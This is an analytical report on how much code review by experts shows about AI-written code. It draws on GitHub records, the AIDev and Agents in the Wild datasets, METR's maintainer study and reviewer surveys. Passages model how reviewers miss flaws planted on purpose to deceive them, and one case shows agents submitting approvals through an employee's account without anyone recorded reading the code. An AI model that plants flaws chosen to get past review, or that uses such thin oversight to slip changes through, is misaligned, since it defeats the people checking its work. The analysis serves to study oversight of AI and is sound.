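# What Expert Acceptance of AI-Written Code Shows About Its Trustworthiness

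## What is being claimed when an expert accepts an AI-written change?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change goes in. Until recently the author was nearly always a person. AI coding agents, which are language models that can read a project's files, edit them and submit the result, now write many of the changes that experienced programmers review. When one of those programmers accepts a change, other people tend to take it as evidence that the code is good, and sometimes that the AI is reliable. How strong that evidence is depends on what accepting a change involves and how often reviewers accept bad code.

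### From submission to merge

If a payroll program miscalculates overtime on public holidays, a developer might give the problem to a coding agent. The agent writes a patch, a proposed set of edits to the program's code, and submits it to the project with a description so that others can review it and accept or refuse it. Programmers call that submission a pull request. This is an agent-authored pull request because the agent did most of the writing, even though a person started the agent. In real cases, authorship is often less clear. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners, note that reviewers rarely know who wrote each line and have to infer it from things like the description and the contributor's behaviour.

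Automated tests, which are programs that run the code and check its results, come next. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, they don't always start by themselves. By default, a person must give permission before automated jobs run on pull requests from Copilot, GitHub's own agent, because those jobs may have access to a project's secrets. This permission only allows the jobs to run and isn't a judgment of the code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step. A project can also refuse to merge a change until certain tests pass, but under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required test that the system skipped still counts as satisfied. A "loose" setting also allows tests to run against an out-of-date copy of the project, so they may fail after the change is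 merged.

Then a reviewer reads the patch and can comment, request changes, or approve it, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. An approval records the reviewer's decision that the patch may be merged. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent revises the patch and the reviewer looks again, and this may happen several times. The developer who gave Copilot the task can also review the result, but if the project requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count. Another reviewer has to approve the patch, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

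Since September 2026, that other reviewer can be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can limit which files it covers. In a project that uses it, the number of approvals no longer shows how many people looked at the change.

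Finally, a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, merges the patch, adding it to the project's code. Approval or merging happens without the other more often than an outsider might expect. A project has to turn on required review, and even then administrators are exempt by default, so a patch can be merged with no approval on record. An approval also applies only to the version of the patch that the reviewer saw. GitHub can cancel the approval if someone edits the patch afterwards, but that setting is optional too. "Acceptance" can refer to either approval or merging when the difference doesn't matter.

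If a defect turns up later, someone may write a follow-up fix or revert the whole patch. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* describes a tag that developers add to a fix to identify the change that introduced the bug, which is a patch that someone once accepted.

### Four conclusions people draw

Suppose the payroll patch goes in. Someone who hears about it might conclude any of the following:

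- The patch does what the developer asked. Holiday overtime now comes out right.
- The patch breaks nothing else. Ordinary overtime and the year-end tax report still work.
- The patch contains no hidden flaw, meaning a defect that is present at acceptance and that the reviewer hasn't noticed.
- The agent can be trusted with the next task.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. A test of the holiday case directly checks whether the patch does its job, and the project's older tests check whether it breaks anything else, though only in the behavior they cover. The absence of hidden flaws is harder to support. A hidden flaw might be a holiday rule that nobody thought to test, or a security hole unrelated to overtime. When a reviewer reports finding no such flaws, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched.

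Organisations' written definitions of approval tend to cover less than this list. In Google's published account of its process, an engineer who marks a change "looks good to me" vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language must agree that it follows the house style. One person usually gives all three approvals. The Linux kernel's wording is more guarded. A kernel reviewer states that the patch is worthwhile and "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion", but expressly does not guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or work properly in any given situation. Because the statement covers only known issues, a reviewer can honestly make it about a patch that has a hidden flaw.

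Accepting a change doesn't vouch for its author. People still extend trust from one accepted change to the next, and some tools build in this habit. Under two of GitHub's settings for public projects, an outsider with one merged change can have automated jobs run on later pull requests without approval. GitHub warns that a malicious user could qualify by getting a harmless change accepted.

With an agent, it is also unclear whether the trust has been earned by the model or by the person who prompted it and submitted the result. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* settles this by rule for the kernel project. It makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole, and forbids AI agents to sign off on anything. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues similarly put less emphasis on the author's track record for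 AI-written pull requests, and more on the expertise of whoever did the prompting. A single approval isn't enough to judge the AI system itself, which would take many patches and some further assumptions.

### Review has other purposes

Reviewers have good reasons to spend much of their effort on things other than flaws. In *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the top motivation for 44% of the programmers. For 39%, it was improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness, such as making it more readable or removing unused parts. Others mainly wanted to share knowledge across the team or let colleagues know what was changing. The comments focused less on defects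 than these motivations would suggest, with only 14% concerning defects, mostly small logic errors, and 29% concerning code improvement. Five of the 570 comments were about security.

The patches may have had few defects, but Bacchelli and Bird's interviews led them to doubt this explanation. Some developers complained that reviewers focus on easy errors, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose that demands the most understanding of a change. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught". The comment counts can't show how much reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many defects there were. The study also covers only code written by people at one company in 2012. It does support the weaker claim that an approval can follow a discussion that was mostly about something other than whether the code works.

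Google's account is similar. Its engineers were a little surprised that review benefits the company less as a check on correctness than as a way to make sure other people can understand and maintain the code in years to come. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and several expected human review of AI-generated code to continue partly so that somebody remains answerable for it, including in court. So when an expert approves the payroll patch, the company gains, in part, a person who has read the code and will answer for it. That is useful even if the reviewer was unlikely to catch a subtle error, but it isn't evidence that the patch has no such error.

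### Approval as an imperfect test

A reviewer can be treated like a medical screening test, which catches some cases and misses others. Let p be the share of flawed patches among those that reach the reviewer. Let m be the miss rate, the share of flawed patches that the reviewer accepts, and let a be the share of sound patches that the reviewer accepts. Then a fraction pm of all patches is both flawed and accepted, and a fraction (1 - p)a is both sound and accepted. The flawed share among accepted patches is therefore

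pm / (pm + (1 - p)a)

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patches are flawed (p = 0.20), and the reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones (a = 0.80).

| Miss rate m | Flawed patches accepted | Sound patches accepted | Flawed share among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 640 | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 640 | 3.0% |

In the top row m equals a, and we learn nothing from approval, because 20% of the patches had flaws before review and 20% of the accepted ones have flaws after it. The obvious cause is rubber-stamping, or approving changes with little or no inspection. Someone who approves everything has m = a = 1. But m also equals a for a reviewer who reads every line and turns down one patch in five purely over naming and layout.

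The example also shows that the miss rate differs from the share of accepted patches that are flawed. The reviewer misses half of all flawed patches, but only 13.5% of the accepted patches are flawed. The odds that an accepted patch is flawed are the odds before review, p / (1 - p), multiplied by m / a, so review changes the odds only through the ratio of m to a. If the reviewer becomes twice as strict with all patches, with m falling from 0.50 to 0.25 and a from 0.80 to 0.40, half as many patches are accepted, but 13.5% of them are still flawed.

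This matters when interpreting reports that people review AI-written code more strictly. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written pull request if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. If reviewers act on this, m should fall, but presumably a would fall too, and a survey of what reviewers say they would do can't show which falls faster.

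The starting share p matters just as much. With the careful reviewer in the bottom row (m = 0.10, a = 0.80), 11% of accepted patches will be flawed if half of the author's patches are flawed, but only about 0.25% will be if 2% are. The chance that an accepted patch is flawed therefore depends on the author as well as the reviewer, and for a new AI system p may be unknown.

Applying the formula also requires deciding what "flawed" means. A reviewer might almost never accept a patch that fails at its stated job but quite often accept one with a security hole, so each kind of flaw needs its own p and m. Automated tests run before review stop some flawed patches, which lowers p, but the flaws they miss may also be hard for people to see, which would raise m. The value of m can also change for a single reviewer, and would rise with habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeated exposure to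 similar changes. Measuring m requires knowing which patches were flawed, so researchers often test reviewers on code whose defects the researchers already know.

### Accidental and planted flaws

The biggest difference in m may come from how the flaw got there. An accidental flaw sits wherever the author went wrong, regardless of where a reviewer will look. A planted flaw is put in on purpose, either to test reviewers or to deceive them. An author who wants to deceive has a reason to choose flaws that reviewers will accept, so m could be far higher for those than for accidental flaws. Experimenters also choose which flaws to plant, and these may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. A miss rate measured on one kind of flaw therefore may not apply to another.

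A second invented example shows how an overall figure can hide this. Of 1,000 patches, 190 have accidental flaws, 10 have flaws planted to deceive, and 800 are sound. The reviewer misses 10% of the accidental flaws and 80% of the planted ones, and accepts 80% of the sound patches as before. The accepted patches then include 19 with accidental flaws, 8 with planted flaws and 640 that are sound. Review has cut the share of flawed patches from 20% to 4%, but that reduction is all in accidental flaws. The share with planted flaws has risen slightly, from 1.0% to 1.2%, because the reviewer rejected most of the patches with accidental flaws and accepted those with planted flaws at the same rate as sound ones.

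## How often does a person examine AI-written code before it is merged?

When nobody reads a patch, we learn no more from its merge than from the automated tests, so before asking how many flaws reviewers miss, we need to know how often they read the code. Researchers have mostly tried to find this out from GitHub's public records, which show who commented on, approved or edited a pull request and when it was merged, but not what anyone read.

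### The AIDev dataset

Much of this research uses AIDev, a collection of agent-authored pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They searched GitHub for marks that coding agents leave behind, such as a bot account's name or a line crediting the agent as co-author. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a larger version in *AIDev*, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects and a cutoff of 1 August 2025. The pull requests come from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, and Anthropic's Claude Code. The dataset also includes comments, review verdicts and edits for 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects, and their number is a rough measure of popularity.

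Codex accounts for 87% of the full AIDev collection and Claude Code for about half a percent. The collection contains no private company code and no agent-written patches that aren't identifiable as such, and agents have become much more capable since August 2025. Its labels are also imperfect. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67% of them, both an agent and a person in 22%, and a person alone in 6%. The rest were unclear.

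For comparison, AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-authored. Li and colleagues took these only from projects with at least 500 stars, a restriction that matters a great deal to the comparison.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no review activity on 61.38% of the 33,596 agent-authored pull requests, merged or not. But in the projects where AIDev also has human-authored pull requests, 28.92% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.52% of the people's.

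The table splits the agents' pull requests into those from the shared projects and those from all other projects. The figures for the other projects come from subtracting Duma and colleagues' shared-project group from their group of all the agents' pull requests.

| Author and projects | Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed by AI only | Some visible human participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
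| Agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agents, projects without a human sample | 23,980 | 74.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Agents, shared projects | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| People, shared projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The 61.38% figure mostly reflects projects that the comparison with human-authored pull requests leaves out. Those pull requests all came from projects with at least 500 stars, so the shared set excludes less popular projects. These probably have fewer people available to review code, and some may have only one regular developer.

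The mix of agents may also affect how much review a study finds. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analyzed agent-authored pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, and Codex wrote about 65% of them. Codex's share was 38% in Li and colleagues' earlier sample from projects with at least 500 stars. People merge Codex's pull requests unusually quickly, so a sample with more of them would probably show less review. Even within the shared projects, Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

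The table's last column shows almost equal human participation for agents' and people's code in the shared projects, but it can include people who didn't examine the code. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the comments people left were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues class most of the remaining comments as human review, a category that ranges from detailed criticism to "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

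The opposite error, counting a reviewed pull request as unreviewed, is also likely. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, though they acknowledge that someone may have approved it silently. Their total of 39,122 review comments exactly matches the size of AIDev's table of discussion comments, and AIDev keeps its 28,875 review verdicts in a separate table. If they used only the discussion comments, their counts omit reviewers who clicked "approve" and wrote nothing. The true share of agent-authored pull requests with no recorded review could therefore be lower than 61.38%.

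### Reading that happens before the pull request

Some developers read an agent's work before there is a pull request to comment on, and differences between agents are part of the evidence for this. Dao and colleagues found that people merged 28.3% of agent-authored pull requests within a minute of their creation. The figure was 42.9% for Codex, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for Copilot. These merges were fairly small, with a median of 68 changed lines, but a minute is very little time to open, read and judge that much code.

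According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, developers in 2025 typically reviewed Codex's work before opening a pull request, while Copilot opened the pull request itself and the developer reviewed it afterward. GitHub's documentation, as quoted in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), states that a human must review and merge Copilot's draft pull requests. A Codex pull request merged in 40 seconds might therefore have been read for half an hour beforehand or not at all, and GitHub's records would look the same either way.

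The account that opens a pull request also affects who counts as its reviewer. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added 174,567 human-authored pull requests to AIDev from the same projects and periods. They then counted merged pull requests on which nobody but the author or a bot had left any feedback:

- 1.7% of those opened by an agent's own bot account (83 of 4,751)
- 19.8% of those written by people without a recorded agent
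- 79.0% of those opened from a person's account with an agent's help

Some of the gap between 1.7% and 79.0% must come from how reviews are counted, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show widespread carelessness. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a patch, reads it and leaves a comment. The developer counts as an outside reviewer if the agent's bot account opened the pull request, but not if the developer's own account opened it, because the comment is then the author's. Gao and colleagues' data can't show how much of the gap this explains. Gao and colleagues suggest the gap may also arise because developers use agents from their own accounts mainly for easy tasks.

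### What happens between submission and the decision

Another way to look for human involvement is to check whether the patch changed during review. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected by hand 364 merged and 353 rejected agent-authored pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed.

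Of the 364 merged patches, 288 (79.1%) showed no revisions by the agent in response to a reviewer's comments and no edits by a reviewer. In 28 others, the agent revised the patch after a reviewer commented, and in another 28, a reviewer edited the patch directly. The remaining 20 were unclear. Reviewers changed 29 of Copilot's 49 merged patches, either directly or through comments, but only one of Codex's 167.

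The 79.1% figure doesn't show whether anyone examined those patches, since a patch can go in unchanged because a reviewer read it closely and found nothing to fix or because nobody read it. Peralta and colleagues describe the pull requests left after their filter as human-reviewed, but some of the rejected pull requests they inspected had closed without any comments, so the filter doesn't establish that a person examined each one.

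The rejections are just as hard to interpret. Only 126 of the 353 (35.7%) reflected a clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests or a reviewer pointing out that the change didn't work. Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates, being abandoned, or having been opened only as a test. Peralta and colleagues could find no reason for the other 117. Some of those may have been bad patches, so agent failures could account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections.

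A project can reject many agent-authored pull requests by closing duplicates and abandoned work, which does not separate flawed patches from sound ones. Merge rates therefore don't measure how strict reviewers are or how often an agent's code is wrong.

### The trend since mid-2025

AIDev covers the first months in which many developers used these agents, and habits may have changed since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed projects for longer in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, using a different collection, Agents in the Wild. They sampled 3,000 projects that had at least ten stars and both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests. For the 2,860 projects they could retrieve, they downloaded pull requests from January 2020 to February 2026.

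In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-authored ones. The share of projects that merged every agent-authored pull request without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge agents' pull requests rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later treated it much like human work.

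That seems plausible, but the trend describes whole projects, so it can't show whether any individual reviewer became more or less careful. Agarwal and colleagues also label a pull request as human-authored when they find no sign of an agent, so the human baseline includes patches that people wrote with unmarked AI help. As more developers work that way, the 14% becomes a weaker measure of how people treat code written without AI.

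In the median project, almost no merges went without review in any month, whether the author was an agent or a person. Among projects that did merge without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which changes to review based on how risky they seem.

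The reviewer may also be the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion and averaged the results across projects over the whole period. For agents' pull requests, "the author" in this table means the developer who started the agent.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
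| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% figure is well above the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and weights all projects equally, regardless of size.

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's depends on how we count the developer who invoked the agent. If we count the agent as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review (the sum of the last three rows). If we count the agent as a tool, the developer is the author checking their own work, and the figure falls to 25.4%. For people's pull requests, only the last two rows count as independent review, which gives 48.0%.

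Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they suit different questions. The developer who asked for the code should count if the question is whether any human looked at it. But that developer chose the task, may share the agent's misunderstanding of it, and probably wants it finished. GitHub doesn't let the person who assigned a task to Copilot give the required approval. By that standard, only about a quarter of the agents' merged pull requests had a visible independent check.

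More recent evidence suggests that review has become thinner in at least one area, leading open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, up to June 2026, these projects' output grew while human review comments per line of code fell. The rate of comments was far lower for accounts that submit automated work in bulk. This is compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues reported, since a project can review more of its pull requests while paying less attention to each line.

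Much less is public about code inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account, and it cannot be checked against AIDev or Agents in the Wild, which cover only public projects.

### Silent reviews and unread approvals

Reviewers often left no comments even before coding agents became common. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) examined pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. In a manual inspection, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as frequent among those without comments as among those with them. A lack of comments is therefore some evidence of a superficial review, though far from proof. The study found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the related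 issues.

The 64.7% can't be compared with Duma and colleagues' similar figure of 61.38%, because Gön and colleagues counted reviews in which the reviewer wrote nothing, while Duma and colleagues counted pull requests with no recorded review. The older figure does show that silence around an AI-written patch need not be a reaction to AI.

Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests with silent reviews tended to have more edits after approval. Even a careful reviewer may not have seen those edits before they were merged.

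When a pull request has no comments, researchers also have little evidence of why it was accepted or rejected. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran studied agent-authored pull requests of this kind in *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) and could look for the reasons only in the code changes.

Even an explicit approval, which seems like better evidence, may not involve a person reading anything. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company's agents used its employees' GitHub accounts, so Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions to find out who had really submitted each approval.

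From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main code, excluding routine bot updates. All had passed the required tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approvals came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the patch also showed signs of an agent's work, although GitHub showed one person approving another person's code.

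Manji made some of those 71 approval decisions personally and had an agent pass them on, left others to the agent, and kept no record of which were which, so the approvals don't prove that all 71 patches went unread. A rate from one small startup also shouldn't be applied to other companies. Still, the case shows that an approval can meet every formal requirement even if no person has read the code.

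The other 192 merges had approvals from the accounts of the company's two engineers, and human involvement varied there too. One engineer told Manji that AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them, usually reading much of the changed code but not every line. Shortly after the study period, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

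## What do experienced reviewers base their verdicts on?

When an experienced reviewer reads an AI-written patch, the verdict may depend on whether the code works, whether it suits the project, and how much the reviewer trusts its source. If a reviewer approves a patch mainly because it is tidy, the approval is weak evidence that the code has no hidden flaws. Researchers have studied these verdicts by giving maintainers patches to judge, asking reviewers what they require, and varying what reviewers know about the author.

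### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

The most direct evidence is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026 by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. AI developers often quote their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An automated grader produces these scores by running tests on each patch. METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches would satisfy the projects' maintainers.

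METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, going by METR's counts for each model, and 31 had failed. Working in private copies of the projects on GitHub, the maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for doing so.

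The maintainers didn't know who had written which patch. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, to see how often maintainers reject code that was once judged good enough. They accepted only 68% of these, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR takes this to mean that whether a nearly mergeable patch gets accepted depends partly on personal judgment. Each patch went to one maintainer, so the results don't show whether the rejections came from disagreement between people, inconsistency in one person, or a change in a project's standards over time.

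For its main result, METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected and divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

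The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty this creates. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the average gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, because those were already part of their projects. If they accepted any for that reason, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

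The gap also varied between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all of pytest's patches, so pytest's gap could reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the code itself.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without their projects' normal automated checks, which METR couldn't run on such old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to do their best. Some may have refused patches they would normally have tried out, and others may have accepted a faulty patch because of METR's assurance. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

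The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR notes that more recent models might do better. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no repeat of the study through 16 November 2026.

The closest successor is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and cites METR's findings among its reasons for building the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how a later version grades patches, using tests hidden from the agent and the maintainers' written criteria. Tests and a language model apply those criteria, and maintainers don't read each patch, so the benchmark can't show whether their own verdicts have changed with newer models.

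### Reasons for refusing a patch that passes its tests

METR's maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. Poor quality included wordy code and code that ignored the project's conventions. Based on METR's chart of these reasons, the technology news site The Decoder reported that many refusals were due to basic functional errors and not just style.

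The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its test-passing patches for functional errors. Claude 4 Opus was barely more successful overall than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

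The refusals over functional problems suggest that maintainers consider how the code behaves and can find problems that tests miss. However, METR didn't check whether each of these refusals was correct, and a maintainer without the usual automated checks could have suspected a bug that wasn't there.

Rejections over quality are harder to interpret. If reviewers reject sound and faulty patches equally often on these grounds, their approval is no better evidence that a patch is sound. But some complaints about quality concern future defects. Lu and colleagues describe a task that asks for a single new function to handle every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria because the lines could end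 up in different places if someone later changed the function.

In FrontierCode, the maintainers could make a requirement either a condition of approval or a preference. Conditions of approval include correctness and limits on performance and on how much of the project a patch touches. Readability and style are usually preferences. Approval under rules like these can therefore show that a patch works and stays within its limits, even if the maintainer dislikes how it is written.

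### Why METR's figures don't give a miss rate

METR found that maintainers are stricter than the tests and that their verdicts are inconsistent. We cannot tell from these findings how often maintainers accept flawed code, because METR had no independent record of which patches were flawed. METR counted a patch as unacceptable when a maintainer rejected it even though it had passed the tests. Nobody checked the accepted patches for flaws that both the tests and the maintainer had missed.

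Very different miss rates would fit the same results. Suppose all 47 human patches were sound, which would mean that maintainers accept 68% of sound patches. Suppose also that they accept sound AI patches at the same rate. The table shows three ways they could then have accepted 39 out of 100 AI patches that passed the tests. The numbers of flawed patches are invented.

| Flawed patches out of 100 | Sound patches accepted | Flawed patches accepted | Miss rate | Flawed share among accepted |
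| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 27 | 12 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 80 | 14 | 25 | 0.31 | 64% |

In the first row, maintainers catch every flaw, while in the last row, most of the patches they accept are flawed. The range of possibilities is even wider if maintainers accept sound AI patches less often than sound human ones, which seems likely given their complaints about style.

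METR came closest to measuring a miss rate with the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These patches covered 27 problems, and maintainers approved a valid patch that the grader had rejected for only one problem. This suggests that maintainers rarely accept code that fails a good test. But the patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they aren't a random sample, and flaws that tests catch may also be easier for people to spot. METR sided with the maintainer in the one disagreement and concluded that the test was wrong, so a study of missed flaws would need some other way to settle such cases.

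### What reviewers say they require

The maintainers in METR's experiment didn't know which patches came from AI. In ordinary work, reviewers often do know or suspect, and many say this changes what they look for. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% reported the same trust and 10.9% reported more. The share with high or very high initial trust was 52.7% for human-written code and 15.5% for AI-written code. Neither programming experience nor review experience predicted lower trust in AI-written code.

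The respondents also described what they do when part of a patch is probably fine but they can't verify it in time. For human-written code, the most common answer was to ask for specific evidence. For AI-written code, it was to block approval (43.9%, compared with 19.4% for human-written code). The share who would approve and record their uncertainty was 19.8% for human-written code and 5.5% for AI-written code.

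Reviewers also approve AI-written code for different reasons than human-written code. For human-written code, 41.0% said they most often approve once tests cover the risky behavior, and 28.5% once they can reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written code, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%.

Reviewers do still use tests. When checking complicated logic, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests for AI-written code, compared with 52.1% for human-written code. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers use tests to investigate a patch but don't treat a pass as enough reason to approve it. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, for instance, both may contain the same wrong assumption about what the program should do.

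The emphasis on personal reasoning is only partly reassuring. Fewer respondents said they trace complicated logic in their heads when it is AI-written (46.2%, compared with 56.4%), even though more said that their own reasoning settles the matter. These answers may not conflict, since the questions differ, but they leave it unclear how thorough the reasoning is. Many respondents also thought that AI-written code is hard to reason about. Of the 158 who said it is harder to approve and explained why, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong.

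A second paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), looks at an earlier decision, whether to accept a change without asking for more explanation. Respondents rated how likely they would be to do so for eight kinds of change, assuming the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for each kind.

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
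| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents' willingness to accept code depends more on the kind of change than on who wrote it. Without an explanation, few would accept security-sensitive code from either a person or an AI, while most would accept cleanup from either. The gap in acceptance between people and AI is largest for restructuring, at 32.6 points. Restructured code should behave as it did before, but existing tests can only partly confirm this. Respondents seem more willing to trust a person than an AI on what the tests can't confirm.

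If reviewers act on these answers, a silent approval of AI-written documentation probably involved less checking than an approval of AI-written login code. The table doesn't show how well they check in either case.

Many respondents also decide whether a patch is worth their time before reading it closely. Two-thirds (66.5%) require AI-written pull requests to pass tests or automated checks first, and 56.9% want a clear description. Just over half put off very large AI-written pull requests that the submitter hasn't divided into clear parts. These conditions make review manageable, but they also favor small, well-explained patches, which can still have hidden flaws.

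### How far to believe the survey

Both papers rely on what people say they do. Respondents may remember their most careful reviews better than their ordinary ones, or give answers that make them look responsible. They may also have pictured a small fix by a familiar colleague when answering about human-written code, and a large change by a stranger when answering about AI. Their answers would then reflect the size of the change or the stranger's lack of a track record as well as the use of AI.

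The survey's layout could have exaggerated the contrast. The question about human-written code always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers were looking for a difference. Randomizing the order would have helped measure this effect. The questions about accepting a change without further explanation also differed slightly, as the AI version asked specifically about human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps in the table as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Their two papers aren't independent evidence on this point, because they share the same respondents and weaknesses.

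Still, respondents weren't uniformly harsh on AI. When asked what convinces them to approve code, about half gave the same answer for human and AI authors, and unclear intent or weak tests made them stop reviewing about equally often for both. This makes it less likely that they simply gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

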